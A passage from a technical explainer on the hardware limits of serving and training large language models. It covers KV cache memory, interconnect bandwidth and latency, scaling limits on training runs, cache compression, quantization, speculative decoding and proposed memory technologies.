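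With flash, the server produced 3.7 times as many output tokens per GPU-hour. Of the requests that succeeded, 97% got their first token within five seconds, compared with 44% without flash. Without flash, 60% of the prefill work went to recomputing context the system had already processed.

WEKA and Nebius both have a commercial interest. In June 2025, WEKA announced a joint service that combines its storage software with Nebius's cloud (WEKA, 2025). WEKA's press release *New Research Challenges GPU Utilization as Measure of Inference Infrastructure* (2026) makes the wider argument that a busy chip may not be a productive one, and attributes this finding to a report by the analyst firm NAND Research.

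The test is better than most vendor tests in some ways. It used realistic sessions and ran long enough to fill the memory. My main doubt is about the baseline.

The 3.7-fold gain is measured against a configuration that uses neither ordinary memory nor flash, which is a weak baseline because operators can already move caches to ordinary memory. Ordinary memory alone would probably have produced some of the gain.

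The number of sessions matters just as much. In the SemiAnalysis test, 384 sessions roughly filled the fast memory of a B300 server running the same model. If WEKA's sessions were about as long, its 512 sessions would have needed room for about 57 million tokens, a third more than the server's fast memory could hold. Flash helps most at the load WEKA tested. With 300 sessions, which might have fit in fast memory, the gain might have been small.

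The 60% figure is consistent with a cache that supplies most of the input. Suppose the server could reuse 95% of each input, so that 5% is new. For 60% of the prefill work to be repetition, the server would have to recompute another 7.5%, and the cache would still supply the remaining 87.5%. Capacity matters because even a modest shortfall in the cache can more than double the prefill work.

Another of WEKA's own tests shows how much the result depends on the set-up. On Oracle's cloud with 2,400 users, compared with ordinary memory, WEKA reported seven times as many tokens served in an hour and ten times the throughput. The gain was larger even though the baseline was stronger, presumably because the load was much heavier.

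Independent evidence supports the mechanism more than the number. The 81.7% gain from ordinary memory is consistent with the mechanism. *DualPath* confirms that agents can reuse nearly all their context, but warns that the link to storage may be too slow. Quilici and colleagues have put off testing flash until a later version, and WEKA staff helped them build their test, so it is not a fully independent check either.

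### Advertised and affordable context

A model's advertised context window is the longest input it will accept. The more users each long conversation displaces, the less of that window a provider can offer at a reasonable price.

If each chip rents for $3 an hour, an eight-chip B300 server costs $24 an hour. With Llama 3.1 70B, the memory for one conversation costs about 3 cents an hour at 8,000 tokens, 47 cents at 128,000 and $4 at a million. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the server has room for 43 million tokens, so a million-token conversation costs about 56 cents an hour. But the server can hold only 43 conversations of that length, compared with the 384 ordinary coding sessions in the SemiAnalysis test.

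Providers can advertise a context window of a million tokens partly because few requests come close to filling it. In SemiAnalysis's runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, half the inputs were shorter than 88,000 tokens and only 1% were longer than 675,000. If every customer used the whole window, the provider would need many more chips or much higher prices.

Some providers have charged extra for long inputs. In 2025 Google doubled the price per input token for Gemini 2.5 Pro when a prompt exceeded 200,000 tokens, and Anthropic did the same for Claude Sonnet 4. Providers also limit how long they keep a cache. Anthropic's default is five minutes, according to Quilici and colleagues. A lawyer who returns to a long contract after a ten-minute phone call may therefore have to wait and pay for the model to process it again.

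### Do agents fail because they run out of memory?

Running out of chip memory does not by itself make an answer wrong. If the server discards a cache and rebuilds it, the model has the same information as before, but the answer arrives later. This delay can cause an agent to fail a task that has a deadline.

As a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, the agent's software typically replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. This is a more serious problem because the summary may leave out a detail that turns out to matter. An operator who is short of memory has a reason to set a lower limit and compact more often, so scarce hardware can make an agent less reliable.

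Agents also fail when nothing is missing from their context. In 2025 Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending-machine business over long periods. Some eventually broke down, but the breakdowns had no clear connection to when the context window filled up. The same year, Yufeng Du and colleagues padded problems to make them longer and found that models did worse as the input grew, even when the padding was only blank space and the models could repeat all the relevant facts. More memory would not have helped in either case. Current models manage much longer tasks, so these experiments are a poor guide to how often such failures happen now.

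When a model fails a long-context test, it can be hard to tell from the result whether the model or the serving software is at fault. Quilici and colleagues describe a test of the serving software SGLang in which a model had to find facts hidden in 127,500 tokens of shared text. It found only 2 out of 128 because the software was putting parts of the cache in the wrong places. After a fix, it found all 128. Someone who saw only the first result could have concluded that the model could not handle long contexts.

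## How do the links between chips limit serving and training?

An operator who runs short of memory or bandwidth can add chips, but how much that helps depends on the links between them.

Large models usually have to be split across several chips. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model with 671 billion weights, takes up 671 GB at one byte per weight, more than twice the memory of a B300 chip. Training typically needs about 16 bytes per weight, or nearly 11 terabytes for this model, because the chips also have to store gradients (the calculated direction and size of each weight's next change) and running averages of earlier gradients.

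The other reason to use many chips is to finish training sooner. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on around 16,000 GPUs for around two months. The same training would have taken one GPU more than 2,600 years.

### Four ways to split a model

| Split | What each chip holds | What crosses the links | How often |
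|---|---|---|---|
| By data | A whole copy of the model, or part of a copy that a group of chips shares | Gradients in training, nothing in serving | Once per update of the weights |
| By layer | Some of the layers | The output of the last layer on the chip | Each time a token passes to the next chip |
| Within a layer | A slice of each weight matrix | Partial results | After every one or two matrix multiplications |
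| By expert | Some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model | Tokens' intermediate results, to the chosen experts and back | Twice per layer |

Splitting the training data across copies of a model needs the fewest exchanges between chips, but each exchange is large. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* that if N chips each hold part of a sum, it takes at least 2 × (N − 1) messages to add up the parts and give every chip the total. With many copies of a model, each copy therefore receives about two numbers per weight at every update. For DeepSeek-V3, at 2 bytes per number, that is about 2.7 terabytes.

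Splitting a model by layer sends much less data between chips, but each chip must wait for the previous one to finish. Operators therefore cut the batch into small pieces and feed them through in sequence, so that the chips can work on different pieces at the same time. This works well only if every chip's share takes equally long. In DeepSeek-V3, the shares can be uneven because the first three layers differ from the rest and there is extra work at the end. NVIDIA sped up training by about 4% just by evening out the shares.

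When a layer is split across chips, they must exchange data so often that operators do this only over the fastest links. Splitting by expert is also difficult, because traffic comes in bursts and many chips may send tokens to the same popular expert at once.

Large training runs combine several methods of splitting the work across chips. The number of chips is the product of the splits, but the traffic from each method grows only with its own split. Several moderate splits therefore move less data than one very large one. The training run for Falcon-180B, an open model from 2023, used 4,096 GPUs to hold 64 copies of the model, each split 8 ways by layer and 8 ways within layers.

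### Bandwidth and latency

Besides its bandwidth, a link has a latency, the delay before any data arrives. Roughly:

time to send = latency + size ÷ bandwidth

One token's intermediate result in DeepSeek-V3 is a list of 7,168 numbers, or about 14 kilobytes at 2 bytes each. Sending it over a link with a latency of 9 microseconds and a bandwidth of 100 GB per second takes 9.14 microseconds, nearly all of it latency. Sending a gigabyte of gradients over the same link takes about 10,009 microseconds, nearly all of it due to bandwidth. Doubling the bandwidth would almost halve the time for the gradients but would hardly change the time for the token's result.

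In a GB300 rack, each chip can send 900 GB per second to other chips in its group and about 100 GB per second over the network to other racks. Nvidia usually adds the two directions together, so it lists the 900 GB figure as 1.8 TB per second. For the newer Vera Rubin rack, NVIDIA (2026) gives 3.6 TB per second.

### One group of 72 or nine groups of 8

The B300 and the GB300 have the same memory and memory bandwidth. Nvidia's partners sell the B300 in servers of 8 chips and the GB300 in racks of 72. Nine B300 servers therefore have about the same silicon as one GB300 rack, but if they work separately, each server must hold its own copy of the model and read it for its own users. The rack can hold one copy, with its experts spread over all 72 chips, and read each weight once for all users.

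For DeepSeek-V3 at one byte per weight, reading the weights takes about 10.5 milliseconds on 8 chips and 1.2 milliseconds on 72. The table shows how many users each arrangement could serve if each user had a 4 GB cache, enough for about 57,000 tokens. It leaves out the time spent on arithmetic and on the links. It also assumes peak memory bandwidth and that every step uses every expert, which is roughly true for large batches.

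| Tokens per second for each user | Users on nine groups of 8 | Users on one group of 72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,670 | 5,020 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 2,090 | 3,430 | 1.6 |
| 60 | 880 | 2,230 | 2.5 |

At 20 tokens per second, memory capacity is the limit, and the rack has more room because it stores the weights once instead of nine times. Memory bandwidth becomes the limit at higher speeds. At 60 tokens per second, each step can last at most 16.7 milliseconds, and an 8-chip server spends most of that time reading weights. A large group of linked chips therefore helps most when users want fast answers.

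Instead of running the nine servers separately, an operator can spread the experts over all of them and send tokens across the network. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 experts in each of 58 layers, and the traffic there and back is about 10 MB per token. With about 31 users per chip, this traffic takes 3.1 milliseconds per step over the network, compared with 0.3 milliseconds over the rack's own links. Counting this time, the nine networked servers could serve about 1,860 users at 60 tokens per second, more than twice as many as when they work separately and not far below the rack's total.

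In practice the network takes more time than that. There are 116 exchanges per step, so a latency of 9 microseconds would add another millisecond. Nvidia also says that bursts of expert traffic collide on shared links and reduce the bandwidth that chips actually get. The problem is real, though Nvidia has a reason to emphasize it because it sells switches meant to prevent it.

Measuring the same chip in both group sizes would settle how large the advantage is. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index. Epoch AI reportedly estimates that a GB300 NVL72 has about 1.9 times the capacity per GPU of B300s in groups of 8. That figure is in the range of the table above, but it is second-hand and needs checking.

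A summary of SemiAnalysis tests, posted on the chip forum SemiWiki, reports a much larger gain, with Blackwell racks reaching up to roughly 100 times the throughput of H100s at high output speeds. But the two systems use different chips and number formats, so most of that gain may not come from the size of the group of linked chips. The GB300 NVL72 and the B300, which the same tests cover, make a better comparison. SemiAnalysis adds that leading AI laboratories already spread experts widely in production, so comparing the rack with servers that work alone probably overstates its advantage.

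### Why training runs may stop scaling

In serving, an operator can always start another copy of the model for additional users. Training produces a single set of weights, so all the chips have to cooperate. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a training run can get before moving data takes longer than the arithmetic. An experiment would have taken millions of GPUs, so they used a mathematical model. In outline, their argument is:

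1. A larger model needs more data. By a common rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, a model with N weights should train on 20 × N tokens. Training takes about 6 operations per weight per token, so the total is about 120 × N². Ten times as many weights means a hundred times as much computation.
2. Batches have to run in sequence. A training batch is the set of tokens, often several million, that the chips process between updates of the weights. The next batch needs the updated weights, so it cannot start early.
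3. The batch can grow only so far. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but past a certain point, the critical batch size, the extra accuracy is worth little and most of the added computation is wasted.
4. Layers also have to run in sequence, because each one needs the output of the one before.
5. If the run has to finish in three months, a larger run needs more chips, and they have to cut the same batches and layers into smaller pieces.

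Small pieces are a problem because the arithmetic shrinks faster than the data moved. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2 × d³ operations and moves about 3 × d² numbers. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, which halves the arithmetic intensity. Once the intensity falls below the ridge point, utilization (the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that goes to useful work) starts to drop.

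Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put that point at about 10^28 FLOP for a three-month run with 2024 technology. Epoch AI puts it at 2×10^28 FLOP, which corresponds to a model with around 15 trillion weights. The limit is lower for the H100 than for the older A100 because the H100's arithmetic improved more than its memory and links did, so its arithmetic units run out of data sooner.

Past this point a laboratory can still train larger models if it is willing to waste much of its hardware. Latency eventually rules out even that. Suppose the chips have to exchange results after each of two matrix multiplications per layer, once on the way forward through the model and once on the way back to compute the gradients. If T is the length of the run and B the batch size in tokens, then:

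shortest possible update = 4 × layers × latency

time available per update = T × B ÷ (20 × N)

The run is possible only if the first is no longer than the second, which means:

N ≤ T × B ÷ (80 × layers × latency)

Epoch AI assumes a latency of 9 microseconds, a model with 120 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and a three-month training run. Each update takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so at most about 1.8 billion updates fit in the run. That is enough to train a model with just under 400 trillion weights, using about 2×10^31 FLOP. Adding chips would not help, because waiting for signals would already take up the whole three months.

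### What would move the limits

Computation grows with the square of N, so a change in the last formula that multiplies N by some factor multiplies computation by the square of that factor. Cutting latency to a tenth would allow ten times as many weights and a hundred times as much computation. Extending the run to six months would raise the latency limit fourfold, although Epoch AI points out that laboratories rarely train for longer than that because the hardware and methods go out of date.

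Batch size is the most important assumption and the least certain. The baseline assumes that batch size grows with the cube root of the number of weights. A 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues found that the useful batch size grows as 17.75 × D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. For a run of 2×10^28 FLOP, this formula gives about 105 million tokens per batch, compared with the 4 million used for GPT-3. When Epoch AI's model uses this formula, the fall in utilization occurs at around 3×10^30 FLOP, 150 times the compute in the baseline.

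Wider and shallower models would also help, since fewer layers mean fewer sequential steps. The baseline assumes depth grows about as fast as batch size, so the two roughly cancel in the latency formula. If developers could keep depth constant while batches grew, the latency limit would rise by many orders of magnitude. Epoch AI considers this less likely than larger batches. It found little published research on how much quality a shallower model would lose.

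Better links between chips have less potential. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that they would improve things by at most a factor of 100 with technology similar to today's. Epoch AI adds that latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance.

Some of the mathematical model's simplifications make the limits look higher than they are. It assumes that every expert gets an equal share of the tokens, and it leaves out the extra data movement that attention can cause. Even so, its prediction changes by a factor of 150 when a single assumption changes, which makes it a weak basis for saying when training will stop scaling. The latency argument is logically stronger, but it also depends on batch size and depth, and it applies to training runs far larger than any company could carry out soon.

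### How close are the largest runs?

The paper is a forecast from 2024, when the largest known run had used about 5×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI expected runs to reach 2×10^28 FLOP in around three years if computation kept growing four- to fivefold a year. That 400-fold increase would take about four years at those rates, so Epoch AI should have forecast 2028 or early 2029.

Companies now publish little about the size of their training runs. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took roughly 5×10^26 FLOP to train, a fortieth of the lower limit of 2×10^28. Extrapolating the old growth rate from these two figures gives between 1×10^27 and 5×10^27 FLOP for late 2026. This is a projection, not an estimate for any actual model, but it suggests that the largest runs are still some way below the limit.

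In June 2026, NVIDIA reported that each GB300 chip performed 1,648 trillion operations per second while training DeepSeek-V3. At that rate, a three-month training run of 2×10^28 FLOP would take about 1.5 million chips.

The lower limit has probably risen since 2024 because more chips now share fast links. The GB300 connects 72 chips this way, up from 8 with the H100, so operators can split layers and experts over many more chips before any of that traffic reaches the slower network. The GB300's links are about twice as fast as the H100's, but its 8-bit arithmetic is about 2.5 times as fast, so the speed changes alone would have lowered the limit slightly. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that fast links between servers could allow runs of about 10^30 FLOP before latency begins to reduce utilization. Racks of 72 chips provide only part of that benefit, since a run with a million chips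 would still span thousands of racks, and they do little about the latency limit.

### What MLPerf measures

The MLPerf Training tests, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measure how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy. This is far less work than training the model in full. Nvidia and its partners supply most of the large-scale results, though Google (2026) also published ten results in the November 2026 round (version 6.1), using its own Ironwood TPUs and Nvidia GPUs.

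The best evidence on scaling in that round comes from Vera Rubin racks training DeepSeek-V3. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that four times as many GPUs cut the time from 16 minutes to about four. Results from different rounds allow rougher comparisons at larger scale:

| Model and chips | Smaller run | Larger run | Increase in chips | Speed-up | Efficiency |
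|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, Vera Rubin | 256 GPUs, 16 minutes | 1,024 GPUs, 4.14 minutes | 4 times | 3.9 times | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Blackwell | 5,120 GPUs, 10 minutes | 8,192 GPUs, 7.07 minutes | 1.6 times | 1.4 times | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3, GB300 | 1,024 GPUs, 8.03 minutes | 8,192 GPUs, 2.02 minutes | 8 times | 4.0 times | 50% |

The first row compares runs from a single round. In the second row, NVIDIA reported the smaller run in November 2025 and the larger one seven months later, so better software may account for some of the speed-up. In the third row, the smaller run is newer, so the true efficiency is probably higher than 50%.

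Still, the theory predicts a fall in efficiency between 1,024 and 8,192 chips. Larger runs split a fixed job into smaller pieces. They also tend to use larger batches, which can need more tokens to reach the same accuracy, and the extra time counts as lost efficiency in MLPerf.

The whole job in the third row takes two minutes. A real run trains for months and usually involves a larger model, which gives each chip more to do between exchanges, so a laboratory with 8,192 chips does not necessarily waste half of them. But a two-minute test provides little information about chips that break down during a long run. The largest clusters in the November round had 10,240 GPUs, according to Koparkar, or about 1/150 of the 1.5 million GB300s needed to test the forecast.

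### Training across several sites

A company that can't get enough power at one site may want to train a model at two. Splitting the training data between them is the natural choice, because the sites then need to communicate only once per update. If each site has a copy of DeepSeek-V3 and they update the weights every ten seconds, each has to send the other about 1.3 terabytes per update, or roughly a terabit per second. That is a high rate, but optical fibre can carry it. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023.

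The distance between training sites matters little while each update takes seconds, because a signal travels 1,000 kilometres through fibre in about 5 milliseconds. At the latency limit, however, an entire update would last only 4.3 milliseconds, so sites that far apart could not exchange anything in time. Training across sites makes it easier to find power and space for a large run, but it makes the latency limit stricter.

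One way around this is to communicate less often. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of chips makes hundreds of updates on its own before the groups combine their results. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's argument does not cover this method, because it assumes that every update uses the gradient from the whole batch. It is not yet known whether such methods work as well at the largest scale, and the answer could matter more than any improvement in the links.

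### Reinforcement learning

Laboratories now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to good results. Much of the computation is inference, used to generate the attempts. The attempts are independent, so different groups of chips, even at different sites, can work on them without exchanging data until they finish.

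The chips that generate attempts need new weights after each update. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Benchmark Records 2.6-Second DeepSeek-V3 Weight Refit* (2026) reports that a new method cut this transfer from 14.9 to 2.6 seconds on H100s, and from 6.1 to 2.3 seconds on GB200s. Even the old method was fast enough for long tasks. An attempt of 100,000 tokens takes about 17 minutes at 100 tokens per second, so a 15-second transfer would add less than 2% to that time.

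A laboratory that spends half its computation on generating attempts could therefore go well past 2×10^28 FLOP in total before the rest of the training reached the limit on data movement. But if each reinforcement learning update has to wait for a round of 17-minute attempts, only about 7,800 updates fit in three months, however many chips the laboratory owns. The laboratory can overlap the rounds by training on attempts from a slightly older version of the model, though attempts that are too old become less useful. Faster decoding would shorten each round, but memory bandwidth limits decoding speed.

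## Can new model designs and new chips remove the limits?

New designs have greatly eased some of the limits. DeepSeek's newest models need hundreds of times less cache per token than its first. But most remedies ease one limit by putting more strain on another, and some reduce accuracy in ways that hardly show up on ordinary benchmarks.

### Shrinking the KV cache

In the original Transformer, each attention head stores its own key and value for every token. With grouped-query attention, several heads share one set, and with multi-query attention, all heads share one. Llama 3.1 405B has 128 heads but stores 8 sets, so its cache is a sixteenth of the size it would be if each head stored its own. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) says that sharing makes models worse, though *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes the loss from grouped-query attention as small.

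Multi-head latent attention instead stores a compressed vector from which the model could rebuild every head's keys and values. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the equations. For each token, every layer does the following:

1. It multiplies the token's vector h, which has 7,168 numbers, by a matrix that reduces it to a vector c of 512 numbers.
2. It computes one more key of 64 numbers, which carries the token's position and serves all the heads.
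3. It stores these 576 numbers. Full keys and values for 128 heads would take 32,768.
4. When a later token arrives, each head needs to compare its query q with the old key, W × c, where W is that head's matrix for rebuilding keys. Since q · (W × c) = (Wᵀ × q) · c, the chip can transform the query once and leave the stored vectors compressed. A similar step deals with the values.

This comes to 70 KB per token over 61 layers, at 2 bytes per number. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) compares that with 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek reports quality comparable to that of ordinary attention.

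Latent attention also does more arithmetic per byte read from memory, because all 128 heads use the same stored vector. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) reports that at very long contexts, arithmetic intensity approaches 512 operations per byte for DeepSeek-V3 but only 32 for Llama 3 405B. The H100's ridge point, where compute and memory bandwidth are both fully used, is about 590, so latent attention nearly balances the two. It requires extra arithmetic, but decode usually leaves compute capacity unused.

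Sparse attention goes further and reads only part of the cache. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), some layers merge neighbouring tokens into single entries, and a scoring step that takes little compute selects which entries get full attention. With a million tokens of context, the Pro model needs 10% as much cache and 27% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, V3.2. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) adds sharing between layers and stores most of the cache in 4 bits.

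| Model | Method | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Grouped-query | 516 KB | 516 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Latent | 70 KB | 70 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Compressed and sparse | about 3.6 KB | about 3.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | The same, shared between layers | 0.89 KB | 0.89 GB |

The million-token figures for the first two models are hypothetical, and the last two rows leave out a small cache for the most recent tokens. Lengthening the context of V4.1-Flash from 4,000 tokens to a million raises its arithmetic per token by only a quarter.

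It is hard to tell how much this compression reduces quality. DeepSeek calls the loss from 4-bit storage marginal and reports that V4.1-Flash is better overall than V4-Flash. But the newer model also has nearly twice as many weights and was trained on about 40% more tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compressing the cache.

The memory saving may also be smaller in practice. In SemiAnalysis's test, an eight-chip B300 server had at most 1,504 GB free for V4 Pro's caches and held 43 million tokens, or up to 35 KB per token. If V4 Pro needed a tenth of V3's 70 KB per token, it would use only 7 KB. Working space and caches for recent tokens probably explain some of the difference.

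Linear attention removes the growing cache. Each head keeps a matrix of fixed size and adds every new token to it, so a million tokens take no more memory than a thousand. But the matrix mixes information from different tokens, so the model may fail to recall an exact detail. Developers therefore tend to combine linear layers with full attention layers. Moonshot's Kimi Linear, from 2025, has three linear layers for each full attention layer, which cuts the cache by up to three quarters.

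Operators can also compress the cache of a finished model, but this is riskier. *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache* (2026) reports a test on 500 mathematics problems with the cache cut to a quarter of its full size. One small reasoning model generated 39% more tokens on average, and another generated 79% more. If reading the weights takes most of the time, as it does with few users, the second model would finish later than with a full cache.

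*Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) tested eleven such methods. On mathematics and science questions, models often kept competitive accuracy while their written reasoning no longer properly supported the answer. A benchmark that marks only final answers would miss this. Accuracy collapsed on tasks that required finding exact facts in a long text.

### Using fewer weights, or smaller ones

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token. For a single user, that cuts arithmetic and weight reading to about 3% of what the model would need if it used every weight, but it still needs enough memory to hold all of them.

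Mixture-of-experts models lose much of their bandwidth saving when many people use them, because different users' tokens need different experts. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts per layer, so with 32 users each expert gets one token on average. Davies and colleagues calculate that, at that batch size and with a short context, DeepSeek-V3 has an arithmetic intensity of 7.7 operations per byte, compared with 62.8 for Llama 3 405B. The load is also uneven. They estimate that with 64 users the busiest expert gets three times the average load, and the other chips have to wait for the one running it. Mixture of experts therefore works best for operators with many users and a large interconnect group.

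Quantization saves memory capacity and bandwidth. The usual method compresses a model after training, and at 4 bits, scores on general tests drop only slightly. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found larger drops on difficult reasoning tests, especially for small models and at 3 bits.

Models can break down completely at 2 bits. The table shows scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The first row comes from *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026), and the others come from *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026).

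| Model | 2-bit score | Score after a remedy | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.8% | 78.3% | Further training with 2-bit weights |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.2% | 74.2% | Detecting loops, with some help from 16-bit weights |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 87.2% | The same, plus a planning step |

Alimaskina and colleagues found that the 2-bit models often repeated themselves until they reached the token limit. These extra tokens could cancel the time saved by generating each token faster.

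Compression may harm agents' performance more than test scores suggest. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) reports that Dong and colleagues tested compressed models on twelve agentic tasks. Compression to 4 bits made tool use and workflow generation 1% to 3% worse, but it reduced accuracy on real-world applications by 10% to 15%. Long tasks can magnify small losses. If a model makes a fatal mistake in 0.2% of steps rather than 0.1%, its chance of getting through 100 steps falls from 90% to 82%.

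### Drafting several tokens at once

Speculative decoding gets several tokens from one reading of the weights:

1. A small draft model writes a few tokens, say three.
2. The large model processes all three in one pass, much as in prefill. This gives its own probabilities for each of the three positions and for the one after.
3. The software checks the draft in order. If the draft model gave a token probability q and the large model gives it p, the software keeps the token with probability min(1, p ÷ q).
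4. At the first rejection, it throws away the rest of the draft and picks a replacement, with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q) for each possible token. If all three tokens pass, it adds a fourth from the large model.

This rule gives exactly the probabilities that the large model would have produced alone, so in principle there is no loss of quality. If each token passes with probability a, the draft has k tokens, and one step of the draft model takes a fraction c of the large model's time, then for a small batch:

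speed-up ≈ (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ [(1 − a) × (1 + k × c)]

*Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured these quantities in vLLM, a widely used serving program. For a 70-billion-weight model, about 75% of draft tokens passed and c was 12.5%. For an 8-billion-weight model, 81% passed but c was 37.5%. With k = 3, the formula gives speed-ups of about 2.0 and 1.4. The measured gain was also much lower for the smaller model, because its draft model was too large relative to the model itself.

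Speculative decoding uses the same idle arithmetic capacity as batching, so it helps less as a server gets busier. With a different drafting method, Liu and colleagues found that the speed-up for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 1.73 times with one request to 1.21 times with 128. *AgentSpec* (2026) tested a coding agent and found a speed-up of more than 2.5 times for one request, but a slowdown when the maximum batch size exceeded 32. *JS$^2$* (2026) also found slowdowns at high load, which began at a larger batch size on an A100 than on a consumer graphics card. DeepSeek's version checks fewer draft tokens when the system is busy. Speculative decoding can therefore speed up a lightly loaded system, but it does little for an operator who is short of chips.

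### Four proposals for hardware

Ma and Patterson propose four directions for hardware, none of which adds arithmetic capacity: high-bandwidth flash, processing near memory, memory stacked on logic, and lower-latency links.

The industry's usual remedy is the next generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM4 reaches about 2,050 GB per second per stack, compared with 1,250 for HBM3E, and raises the maximum capacity from 48 to 64 gibibytes. This helps, but other kinds of memory differ from HBM far more than these two generations differ from each other. The table compares the smallest amount of each kind that could hold DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights, which take up about 800 GB at 4 bits each. It assumes peak bandwidth and evenly spread weights, and ignores caches, arithmetic and links. The HBM4 row uses the slower, 48 GB stack from Ma and Patterson's comparison.

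| Memory | Amount needed | Reading one token's weights | Reading all the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 | 17 stacks | 0.9 ms | 29 ms |
| High-bandwidth flash | 2 stacks | 7.5 ms | 244 ms |
| Ordinary DDR5 | 13 modules | 37 ms | 1,207 ms |
| On-chip memory, Groq | about 3,480 chips | under 0.01 ms | under 0.01 ms |
| On-chip memory, Cerebras | 19 wafers | under 0.01 ms | under 0.01 ms |

The third column applies to a single user and the fourth to a busy server, which needs nearly every expert.

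High-bandwidth flash stacks flash chips the way HBM stacks ordinary memory, and it offers about ten times HBM's capacity at similar bandwidth. Two stacks could generate up to 134 tokens per second for one user, which is good for such a large model, but only about four per user on a busy server. Matching HBM4's speed would take as many flash stacks as HBM4 stacks, at up to twice the power per stack. Flash also wears out with repeated writing and takes microseconds to respond, so Ma and Patterson recommend using it for weights and slowly changing reference material, and keeping KV caches in ordinary memory or HBM.

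The same tradeoff is sharper for cheap chips with ordinary memory. Thirteen DDR5 modules could give one person up to 27 tokens per second. That might be enough for a small office running a large model privately, but it would be far too little for a popular public service.

Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026) take the opposite approach in *RPU*, arguing that fast systems already have too much memory capacity because buyers of HBM have to pay for capacity to get bandwidth. They propose small stacks that cost 1.8 times as much per gigabyte but give five times the bandwidth per dollar. In simulation, their decode chip cut latency on a 405-billion-weight model up to 45-fold compared with H100s at equal rated power. Nobody has built the chip, so this figure is better evidence of the idea's potential than of how a product would perform.

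Processing data near memory and stacking chips both shorten the distance data travels. Ma and Patterson estimate that placing processors on separate dies beside the memory would give two to five times the standard bandwidth per watt. Putting them inside the memory dies could give five to ten times, but software would have to split the model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely interact. Stacking memory on logic can raise bandwidth further, though the stack is harder to cool. Designers can limit the heat by running the arithmetic units slowly, which matters little for decode.

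Operators can also give prefill and decode separate machines, and many already do. Adiletta and colleagues found that four H100s drew 90% of their rated power in prefill and only 34% in decode, so the same design does not suit both stages equally well. With separate machines, each user's cache has to cross the network. For an 8,000-token input, the cache is 2.6 GB with Llama 3.1 70B and takes about 50 milliseconds to send over a 400-gigabit link. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it would be about 7 MB.

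### How fast could decode become?

Davies and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, built a model called LIMINAL to estimate how fast future hardware could write for one user. It calculates:

time per token = max(arithmetic time, memory time) + waiting time

The waiting time comes mainly from exchanges between chips, three per layer. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers, so each token needs 378 exchanges. LIMINAL assumes that each one takes 1.5 microseconds in a large group of chips, which adds up to 0.57 milliseconds per token. With that delay, even a system with infinitely fast memory could produce at most about 1,760 tokens per second. Ma and Patterson's fourth proposal matters because latency increasingly limits decode as memory gets faster. They suggest switches that do some of the arithmetic and networks with fewer hops. They also consider substituting an old or made-up result when a message arrives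 late, if the answer stays good enough.

With 128 chips and HBM3E, LIMINAL gives 776 tokens per second for this model at a short context. Davies and colleagues conclude that existing and near-future memory can deliver 1,000 to 2,500 tokens per second on leading models. At 10,000 tokens per second, each exchange would have to take less than 0.27 microseconds even if reading and arithmetic took no time. They therefore argue that such speeds need new algorithms that use smaller models, use shorter contexts or produce more tokens in parallel.

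Some of those algorithms are starting to appear. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, so the same assumptions would put its ceiling at about 5,600 tokens per second. Speculative decoding can produce more than one token per pass, so 10,000 tokens per second looks difficult but possible.

A revised abstract gives LIMINAL's mean absolute error as 7.6%, but an earlier version of the paper reported much larger gaps. LIMINAL predicted that one operation would take 146 microseconds, but it took 736 on a real H100, mostly because of software overhead. For three complete language models, LIMINAL's predicted speeds were 1.6 to 2.3 times those in a detailed simulation of a commercial chip. Its results are better read as upper limits on speed than as forecasts of what users will get.

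### Chips that keep weights on board

Groq and Cerebras designed chips that hold the weights in SRAM, the fast memory on the chip. A Groq chip has 0.23 GB of SRAM, and a Cerebras processor, which is made from an entire silicon wafer, has 44 GB. Even a 70-billion-weight model needs four wafers or hundreds of Groq chips. Ma and Patterson note that both companies later had to add external memory.

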